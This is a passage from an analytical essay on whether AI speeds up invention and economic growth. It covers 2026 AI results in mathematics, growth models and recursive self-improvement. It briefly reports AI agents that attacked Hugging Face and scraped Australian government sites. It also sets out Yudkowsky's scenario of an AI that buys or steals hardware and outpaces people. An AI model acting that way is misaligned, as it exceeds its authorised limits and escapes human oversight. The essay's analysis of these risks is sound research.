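Google DeepMind's hurricane model is just as specialised. Its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In September, the meteorologist Michael Lowry found that the model's five-day predictions of storms' paths that season had been up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Its predictions of storms' strength had been about as good as the center's.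 The center's forecasters treat the model as one of their best tools, but they still write the forecast.

AlphaFold is a method of invention, because a biologist who knows a protein's shape can look for a drug that fits it. The hurricane model gives people an extra day to prepare, which could save many lives, but it doesn't help anyone invent anything.

Neither system can do the other's job. The techniques behind them are much more widely useful than the finished programs, and DeepMind used neural networks for Go, then proteins, then storms. But each time, DeepMind's staff had to supply the general-purpose intelligence that connected these fields, by finding the data, adapting the design and training a new system.

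### What general models did in 2026

Large language models are trained on a broad body of text and code, and people give them new tasks in words. Their best results in autumn 2026 came in three areas that would once have seemed to need different specialists.

One was the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether a set of yes-or-no variables can meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. With 100 variables, trying every combination could take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. The hypothesis said, roughly, that no method can escape this kind of exponential growth on the hardest puzzles. A running time of 2 to the power √n, where n is the number of variables, would be enough to refute it (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). For 100 variables, that would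 be only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, steps. The actual algorithms also improve on exponential growth, but by much less.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens (very roughly 10 million words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI's model independently reached a similar result. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

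The discovery has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the about 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was a more famous problem. It is the conjecture that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, which implies that the prime numbers never stray too far from their expected pattern. In August, an unreleased version of Claude raised the share of zeros known to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%, Anthropic reported. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude.

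The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the right statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

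Alpöge had the idea of combining two arguments from a simpler setting, and steered Claude to the right place to try it. Claude then found many of the hardest steps, including some that amazed him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's comparison of these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore better evidence of how hard a problem people and AI can solve together than of what AI can do alone.

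People have also been slow to understand the proof. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the code himself and then began a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. After two days the draft had reached 265 pages and still relied on 13 statements it didn't prove. People have understood other AI proofs sooner. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a related result in October.

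The third area was software. Programmers usually test a program by running it on many inputs, which can miss the one input that makes it fail. Formal verification proves that no such input exists, but it used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

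People set the targets for these proofs, which cover 239 test programs from an existing Google project, and engineers at Anthropic and Theorem ran the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of one kind of processor and operating system. A library could still give wrong answers without crashing.

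### How general are they?

Claude worked in all three areas, though not always in the same version. Anthropic used an internal research model for the 3-SAT algorithm, but customers could also use a Claude model for serious mathematics. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how, in July, Alpöge used one such model, Claude Fable 5, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. People also use Claude models to write letters and plan holidays, which they can't do with AlphaFold.

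An earlier project suggests that generality adds breadth. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, has a language model propose short programs, scores them automatically, and builds on the best ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), a team of mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in several areas. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36. No single expert works in all those areas, though Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the team, said that an expert in the right area might have got any one of these results in a few months.

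These successes are all in subjects where a computer can check the answer, an advantage AlphaGo Zero also had in Go. That makes them a weaker reply to Acemoglu, because a brittle model that goes wrong 99 times out of 100 can still produce a correct proof if Lean rejects the 99 failures. A doctor testing treatments can't filter out a model's mistakes this way. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, was more hopeful in 2026. According to The Decoder, he thought that models were strong at code and mathematics and that their reasoning kept getting more general.

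Current models are general across mathematics, computer science and programming. They can attempt a far wider range of problems than AlphaFold, but the 2026 results don't show that they can make discoveries equally well in every field. In protein folding and hurricane forecasting, specialised systems still produced the results that made the news.

### Many services or one agent?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the world could have superintelligent capabilities without building one general agent. Research and engineering already consist of many tasks, such as proposing designs, running simulations and checking results. A separate AI service could do each one, with a limited job and budget and a deadline. Developing AI also consists of such tasks, so services could help people build new services. Eventually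 there would be a service for nearly everything, including building any service that was missing.

Drexler claimed that people wouldn't have to build general agents, though he didn't deny that they could. A company that wants a better battery needs a design, a test plan and a factory layout, and none of these requires a machine with its own long-term plans for the world.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous American writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would soon turn AI tools into agents, which act on their own, even if everyone would feel safer with tools. A program that only recommends share trades will lose money to one that trades by itself, because it has to wait for a person to approve each trade. A system that can choose which experiment to run, which data to collect or which calculation to spend time on will also learn faster than one that takes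 whatever its users supply.

Gwern's economic reason has held up well. In September 2026, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) says Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. At ten minutes each, just approving them would have taken a mathematician about two and a half years of full-time work, which was a strong reason to let the system work by itself.

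But the way Claude works also resembles Drexler's services. In Anthropic's published record of Claude's August work on the Riemann hypothesis, one session assigned jobs to other copies of Claude. Some worked on parts of the proof and others refereed the results. Each copy had a bounded task, as Drexler imagined, but the same general model filled every role, so nobody had to build a separate theorem-prover and referee. Drexler seems to have been right that dividing up the work is useful, but to have overestimated how much this would favour specialised systems.

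Bostrom expected a general superintelligence to show initiative and make its own plans. Claude and its rivals aren't superintelligent in his sense, but they already plan for days at a time. They mostly pursue goals that someone else has set, and they stop when the job is done, so they're closer to tools in that respect even though they work like agents. But giving an agent a limited task doesn't guarantee that it will stay within those limits. Gans mentions AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and others that extracted data from Australian government websites.

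### Does the argument need generality?

AlphaFold shows that an AI system can change how people invent things in one field without being general. A narrow system could even produce the feedback in premise 4. A program that only made AI training cheaper would help people develop its successors.

Premise 3 is harder to satisfy, because it requires that a change in the producer affect all its products. A single narrow tool can't do that. A thousand might, but if each took ten people two years to build, the whole set would take 20,000 person-years. Many fields also lack a dataset comparable to the 170,000 protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. A general model can try a new task on the day someone thinks of it. Drexler answers that AI services could build the missing tools. But a system that can produce a competent tool for any field, including fields its makers never considered, is general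 in the sense that matters here, even if it consists of many parts.

Generality matters most for replacing the inventor. Developing a drug involves reading papers, choosing a target, fixing broken code, interpreting strange results and persuading a regulator. AlphaFold speeds up only one of these steps. Narrow tools could take over the predictable steps one at a time, but inventors spend much of their day on problems nobody predicted, and no one can build a specialised tool for those in advance. Replacing researchers in even one field therefore probably requires a fairly general system, though it could be hopeless at everything outside that field.

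## What happens to growth if machines do the inventing?

If a system could replace researchers in every field, premise 3 implies that they would all speed up, but it doesn't specify by how much or for how long. Economists have spent decades studying how new ideas lead to growth, and their models help with these questions. In these models, people produce ideas from research effort, much as farmers produce wheat from land and labour.

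### The idea production function

A common version of the model fits on one line:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas. Nobody can count ideas, so economists usually measure A by productivity, which is how much people produce from a given amount of labour and equipment.
- dA/dt is the speed at which that stock grows.
- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it's lower, they find fewer than that, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
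- φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. A positive φ means that old discoveries help, as calculus helped physicists. A negative φ means that people have already found the easy ideas and the rest take more work.
- δ (delta) is a constant that converts research effort into ideas.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of productivity, δ · R^λ / A^(1−φ). If φ is exactly 1, A drops out, so a fixed number of researchers keeps productivity growing at a constant rate forever, and hiring more raises that rate permanently.

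If φ is below 1, the bottom of the fraction grows along with the stock of ideas, so the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage gain each year. Growth stays steady only if research effort keeps growing too. In the long run:

growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of R) / (1 − φ)

This is true even if φ is, for example, 0.5, because old ideas then help, but not enough. So a one-time improvement in how people do research permanently raises the growth rate if φ is 1, but if φ is lower, it raises only the level of technology in the long run.

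### Falling research productivity

Many growth models have assumed that φ is 1, which implies that research productivity stays constant. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this by measuring research productivity and found that it fell in almost every case it examined.

In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Growth hadn't risen with it, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, productivity halves about every 13 years, so the US must double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace.

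Research productivity has fallen within individual fields. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. Opening new fields, as people did when they moved from steam to electricity to computer chips, does not seem to have made up for this, because the national figures include the new fields and show the same decline.

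The decline isn't equally steep everywhere. Research productivity in cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. In chips, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a φ of about 0.8, the mildest diminishing returns they found in any technology. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies added researchers so quickly.

Critics dispute the measure. The OECD points to US corn, where yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels a year between 1980 and 2008 while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. The yearly gain didn't shrink in bushels, but it did in percentage terms, because 1.5 bushels is a smaller share of a bigger harvest. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. Percentages are the right measure for a question about growth rates, but a falling percentage doesn't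 show that researchers have run out of useful things to find.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from this research. With those values, each time productivity doubles, a further 1% gain takes eight times as much of researchers' time.

Suppose productivity is growing by 1.5% a year, and AI makes every researcher ten times as productive overnight. If the number of researchers keeps growing as before, the formula gives growth of 15% a year at first, about 3.5% after ten years and 2.4% after twenty, and it keeps falling towards 1.5%. The lasting effect is on the level of productivity, which ends up a little more than twice as high as it would otherwise have been.

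### Automating research one task at a time

AI is unlikely to improve all of research at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models research as a large number of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines.

The results depend on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a drug company can run computer simulations almost for free but needs people to test each drug on patients. The elasticity is high if a million extra simulations let the company skip most of the tests, and zero if every drug needs the same tests regardless. When the elasticity is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of simulation leads to a finite number of drugs.

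If the elasticity were above 1, researchers wouldn't be essential, and growth would accelerate without limit as people bought more machines, even if nobody automated another task. Nothing like that has happened, and Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below 1 the natural case.

Suppose machines go from doing 30% of research tasks to doing 50%, and automation then stops. Researchers can concentrate on the remaining half, so ideas come faster for a while. But it is much easier to keep adding machines than researchers, so the tasks left to humans soon limit the pace of research. If φ is below 1, growth returns to its old rate.

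Suppose instead that automation continues, and each year machines take over the same fraction of the tasks that people still do. Growth is then faster than it would be without automation, but it doesn't accelerate. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* describes a world where machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year. After a century, people do only 10% of the original tasks. The number of inventors grows by 0.7% a year and automation frees another 2.3%, so each remaining task gets about 3% more human effort every year. Each technological step takes twice as much work as the last. Effort that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, so the world advances one step about every 23 years, whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%.

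Here, growth depends on how fast research is being automated, not on how much already has been. This may be another reason US growth stayed near 2% while researchers handed typesetting, statistics and library searches to computers.

It also means that just maintaining current growth might take a good deal of automation, because the number of researchers can't double every 13 years forever. If φ is −2 and tasks can't substitute for one another, keeping productivity growth at 1.5% without adding researchers would require machines to take over about 4.5% of the remaining human tasks each year, or half of them every 15 years.

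### Why the last tasks matter most

In the earlier example, a scientist finished projects 10 times as fast when a machine did 90% of the work, and 100 times as fast when it did 99%. The table extends that example, and its last column shows how much higher productivity would eventually be, using the idea production function with φ = −2.

| Share of research time automated | Research speed, at most | Long-run productivity, at most |
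|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.6 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 10 times |

Automating the first 90% of the work makes research 10 times as fast, and automating the next 9% makes it 10 times as fast again.

By contrast, each doubling of a train's speed saves less time than the one before. On a journey of 600 kilometres, going from 100 to 200 kilometres an hour saves three hours. Doubling the speed again saves another hour and a half, and the next doubling saves 45 minutes. Even an instantaneous train could save only the original six hours. Likewise, the time saved on a single research project can't exceed the time it used to take. But researchers can start another project as soon as they finish one, whereas few travellers want to make 100 times as many journeys.

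The limits of 10 and 100 assume that every project needs the human tasks in full. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, makes a similar calculation for the whole economy but allows some substitution. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, automating 90% of tasks could raise output 100-fold. Part of the gain comes from people moving to the remaining 10% of tasks, and part from using abundant machine work in place of some human work.

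Jones and Tonetti get a far smaller number from a related calculation. They suppose that machines become infinitely productive at all the cognitive work people now do, which they put at a third of the economy. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, output rises by only 18%. The number is smaller partly because they assume less substitution and automate a smaller share of the economy, but also because they leave out the gain from people moving to the work that remains. Millions of former office workers would presumably find other work, so 18% seems too low except in the short run.

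### When machines do everything

Once machines can do every research task, a country can expand its research effort by buying more machines as it gets richer. Economic growth doesn't increase the population in the same way, since people in rich countries don't generally respond to it by having more children.

In Clancy's version, each technological step still takes twice as much work as the last, but it lets people build ten times as many robot inventors. Each step therefore takes a fifth as long as the one before. If the first takes a century, the next three take 20 years, four years and less than a year. But if the number of robots less than doubled with each step, progress would slow.

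Whether the number of machines would grow fast enough depends partly on whether machines also do the rest of the economy's work. Suppose machines do all the research, but people still make all the goods. If φ is −2, doubling the number of research machines eventually raises productivity by about 26%. An economy that produces 26% more can build only about 26% more machines, so each round of the loop is weaker than the last. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines do only the research, growth can explode when φ is above zero. The estimate of φ for the US economy is well below zero.

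Now suppose machines make all the goods as well. Doubling the machines doubles output directly, and the new ideas raise it by a further 26%, to about 2.5 times the old level. That is enough to build more than twice as many machines, so growth speeds up with each round. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate even if doubling the machines directly raised output by only about 60%, perhaps because land was scarce. Bloom and colleagues' findings are therefore a strong reason to doubt that automating research alone would cause explosive growth, but they don't rule it out if machines do everything.

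In these models, an "explosion" can mean either that growth rates keep rising but stay finite, or that output becomes infinite by a particular date. Infinite output is impossible, so in the second case the model must stop describing the world by that date.

Aghion and colleagues list several reasons why it might stop much sooner. One is that good ideas may be scarce whoever looks for them. AI might be a better fisherman, they write, but "it would not change what is in the pond". How much this would limit AI depends on why research has become harder. If the main reason is that people have to learn more before they can contribute, AI could help a great deal, because it can absorb far more knowledge than a person. If people have already found most of the good ideas in a field, AI would face the same scarcity.

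Physics may also limit some essential steps. Vinding argued this about power stations, which have improved only modestly, while computers became about 100 billion times as fast between the Second World War and 2016. Even an unlimited intelligence would produce limited growth if it couldn't improve the physical work that everything else depends on.

### The dispute over explosive growth

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At that rate, output would double in less than three years, compared with more than 20 years at today's pace.

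Davidson starts by noting that growth accelerated a great deal over the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore it by letting people turn extra output into extra workers again. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

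Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. In one of their arguments, growth could explode without any new ideas. They estimated that if software became as efficient as the brain, about $15,000 of computing would do one worker's job. A country that invested a fifth of its output could then grow by 30% a year just by adding AI workers. This result depends on how much computing the brain does, which is very uncertain. If it does ten times as much as they assumed, such growth would have been unlikely at 2023 prices, but they expected computing to become much cheaper.

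Erdil and Besiroglu also considered nine objections. They thought that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land nearly 100-fold before reaching their limits. Regulation could stop an explosion, but probably only if governments all over the world kept it up for decades. Automation could also be so gradual that the gains are spread over 80 years. They judged each of these obstacles unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but the chance that at least one of them would could still be considerable. They also admit that they are applying growth models far outside the conditions in which the models have been tested.

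Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who co-wrote the work on falling research productivity and the 2019 model, is more cautious. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that the computer on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person using it isn't 100 million times as productive. Computing stopped being the weak link, meaning the task that limits output, and other tasks took its place. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones accepts that automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity did, but he expects growth to accelerate only after machines automate the vast majority of the weak links.

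Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. They had an AI research tool estimate, decade by decade, which essential tasks machines had taken over in American business. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost. Automation therefore accounts for most of modern growth, but it hasn't made growth accelerate.

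They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite by about 2060. In both futures, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year if people always have to do some essential tasks.

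In the slower scenario, the economy's growth rate over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually do everything or people always have to do 3% of the tasks. So even decades of growth figures might not show whether an explosion in growth was coming.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. The post predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case of the version it discusses. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links.

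Both sides of the debate can accept the same equations. In their slow scenario, Jones and Tonetti assume that AI will take over tasks at roughly the pace set by tractors, industrial robots and spreadsheets, so the scenario can't be evidence that AI is like those technologies. It is better read as an estimate of what happens if AI turns out to be ordinary automation. The weakness of their fast scenario is that it applies the record of an exceptional industry to everything from farming to hairdressing. As a result, it begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the long-run American rate.

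### Research or everything else?

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that science will not be the main way AI transforms the economy. They estimated that research and development produced about 20% of the growth in US output per hour since 1988. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so if AI can do both research and other work, most of the money will come from the other work.

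They also argued that research isn't especially easy to automate. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six required nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argued that by the time an AI system could do all of that, it could also do most other jobs, and people would already have seen waves of automation elsewhere.

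The 20% figure probably understates the importance of ideas. Much of the equipment companies bought after 1988 was worth buying only because someone had invented it. A firm that had spent the same money on more typewriters would have gained very little. And by late 2026, AI was settling famous open questions in mathematics even though it had not taken over most ordinary jobs. But mathematics consists almost entirely of reasoning, so we would expect Erdil and Barnett's sequence to fail there first.

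The example of doubling all the machines partly supports them. Most of the extra output came directly from the machines' ordinary work, and only the further 26% came from new ideas. But growth accelerates in this model because research is automated too. Without that 26%, doubling the machines would only have doubled output, and growth would have been steady.

### AI in general, or AI that can do every task?

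The prediction of growth without limit depends mainly on assuming that machines can do every essential task. It doesn't follow just from AI being intelligent or working on invention. In these models, an AI system that does 95% of research is an extremely good tool, but its effect on growth fades unless people keep automating the rest. The main exception is if the tasks it can do are good substitutes for the ones it can't, which would let researchers work around the remaining tasks without automating them.

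So in these models, AI differs in kind from earlier automation only if it can replace people completely, because spending money can then increase the supply of inventors. AI could still speed up other fields long before that, as conclusion 5 of the argument claims, but this might raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate.

Which tasks are essential depends on what we want to predict. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may have to do for decades include running a kindergarten, comforting a patient with dementia and playing professional sport. With 5% of tasks like these and an elasticity of 0.3, their formula implies that infinitely productive machines would raise total output only about 3.6-fold. But designing a battery doesn't require any of this work. If machines could do all the research, and also all the mining, building and manufacturing needed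 to make more machines, the loop could accelerate without these human tasks. Technology might then advance extremely quickly while official growth figures, which include football and childcare, rose much less.

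## Does AI speed up its own development?

An AI system that writes code, plans experiments and interprets the results can help develop its successor, and a better successor can do more of the work on the system after that. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is the strongest candidate for a difference in kind between AI and other technologies. Chip designers have long used computers to design computers, but people had to do the thinking in every round, whereas AI research improves the system's ability to do that thinking.

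In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) showed that AI can contribute to several parts of AI research. He expanded small collections of documents into larger and more varied training text so that a model could learn more from them. He also had a model improve its own basic training by generating extra data, and had AI search through more possible learning algorithms than researchers could explore by hand. He called the work a small step. Whether such contributions accelerate progress depends on how large they are.

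### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky's exchange with Hanson had not settled how strong the feedback loop would be. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this unknown the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A mind can use its thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds, which then supply more thinking. The return is how much thinking they supply relative to the amount invested.

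He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

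The speed of growth also depended on timing. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late ones, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that had to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement would develop far more slowly than one that could rewrite its own software overnight, even if both gained the same amount per round.

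Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would start the reaction. Nobody understands minds that well, so Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- The loop fizzles. Suppose each further step in performance takes ten times as much thinking as the last. A million units of thinking then buy six steps, and putting the gains back in buys almost nothing more.
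- The loop burns steadily, with k slightly above 1. AI does a growing share of the world's research, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- The loop explodes. An AI reinvests its gains quickly, in software and in hardware it can buy or steal, and is far ahead of people by the time the easy improvements run out.

He argued for the third possibility partly from evolution, which didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken for the step before. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified", and natural selection is also a questionable model of a research laboratory. His other argument, which seems better, is that people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in almost everything except their own brains, so we can't tell from the history of human growth what happens when a mind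 can also improve itself.

### The condition for acceleration

The idea production function turns this into a condition that researchers can try to measure. Let A now stand for the ability of AI systems, and suppose they do all the AI research. If twice the ability means twice the research effort, effort rises in step with A, and the formula becomes:

dA/dt = δ · A^(λ+φ)

If λ + φ equals 1, ability grows by the same percentage every year. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, about 13% less at 1.2 (2^−0.2 ≈ 0.87). Below 1, each doubling takes more time, about 15% more at 0.8 (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

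| λ + φ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

In the first few years, the three cases would be hard to tell apart. At 1.2, the doubling times add up to less than eight years, no matter how many doublings there are. The formula must therefore break down before then, like the growth models that predict infinite output.

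Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as φ + λ is greater than 1. If λ = 1, the sum is 1.8 with the estimate of φ for computer chips (0.8) and −1 with the estimate for the whole US economy (−2). Whether AI progress accelerates therefore depends heavily on whether AI software is more like chips or more like the economy as a whole.

Researchers usually estimate a related number, r = λ/(1 − φ), which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research put into it doubles. It crosses 1 at the same point as λ + φ. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At the low end of that range, progress slows down, and at the high end it accelerates sharply. The middle value implies a mild acceleration, with each doubling taking about 11% less time than the last if λ is 1, or 6% less if λ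 is 0.5.

Much of the evidence for r comes from Epoch AI, which compared improvements in software such as chess programs with the growth in research effort behind them. But developers' computers also got faster over those years, so some of the progress Epoch AI credits to people may have come from more computing power for experiments.

### Could a shortage of chips break the loop?

An AI company can copy a good research model in minutes, but the model needs chips to test its ideas, and those can't be copied. Forethought and Epoch AI researchers have argued over how much this matters for a "software-only" explosion, in which AI improves without extra hardware.

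Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so that R = √(labour × computing power). If computing power is fixed, doubling the labour raises R by only 41%, and the exponent in the formula falls from λ + φ to λ/2 + φ. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.2, it falls from 1.2 to 0.7, and progress slows down instead of accelerating. If labour can't substitute for computing power at all, the exponent is just φ.

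*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that computing power for experiments is the only input to better algorithms, which rules out a software-only explosion. The paper adopts this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the model simple, so its forecasts aren't evidence that computing power limits progress.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in 2025, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Labour could easily replace computing power in one version of their analysis, but could hardly replace it at all in another that allowed for the growing size of the leading models. Data from so few companies apparently can't settle the question.

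Davidson answers the chip objection by arguing that researchers can get more from the chips they have. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and better researchers waste fewer experiments. This works well if results from small experiments also hold for large models. The savings are smaller if an idea has to be tested at full size, because companies keep making their largest models larger.

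### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) for doubting that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect that the growth it depends on would not last.

The soaring number of researchers working on chips suggests that good ideas get harder to find. But if λ is near 1, the chip figures are still compatible with acceleration, as long as research effort grows with ability.

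Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, which is Jones's point about weak links. Yudkowsky had offered a partial answer in 2013, arguing that an intelligent agent looks for a way around an obstacle, whereas uranium doesn't rearrange itself when someone inserts a control rod. But if a training run has to last three months, even a brilliant researcher has to wait for the result.

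Physical limits are another of his reasons, since engineers can't keep shrinking transistors that are already close to the size of atoms. This is a good argument against endless growth but a weaker one against a large jump, because AI software could become much more efficient on existing chips.

Thorstad's most interesting objection is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has produced only a linear rise in playing strength. But whether the rise looks linear depends on the scale. On the usual chess rating scale, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Judging whether AI speeds up its own development would require a measure of how much useful research a system can do, and no such scale exists.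 Thorstad is therefore right that nobody has shown that doubling computing power doubles research ability, but the chess record doesn't rule this out.

These objections make it reasonable to expect that an intelligence explosion would eventually slow down. They are weaker reasons to think that one can't start, and Thorstad's view is compatible with AI making AI research several times faster.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

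From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

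METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one. Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up at the time of the assessment, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

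The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data and falling to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The faster trend becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included.

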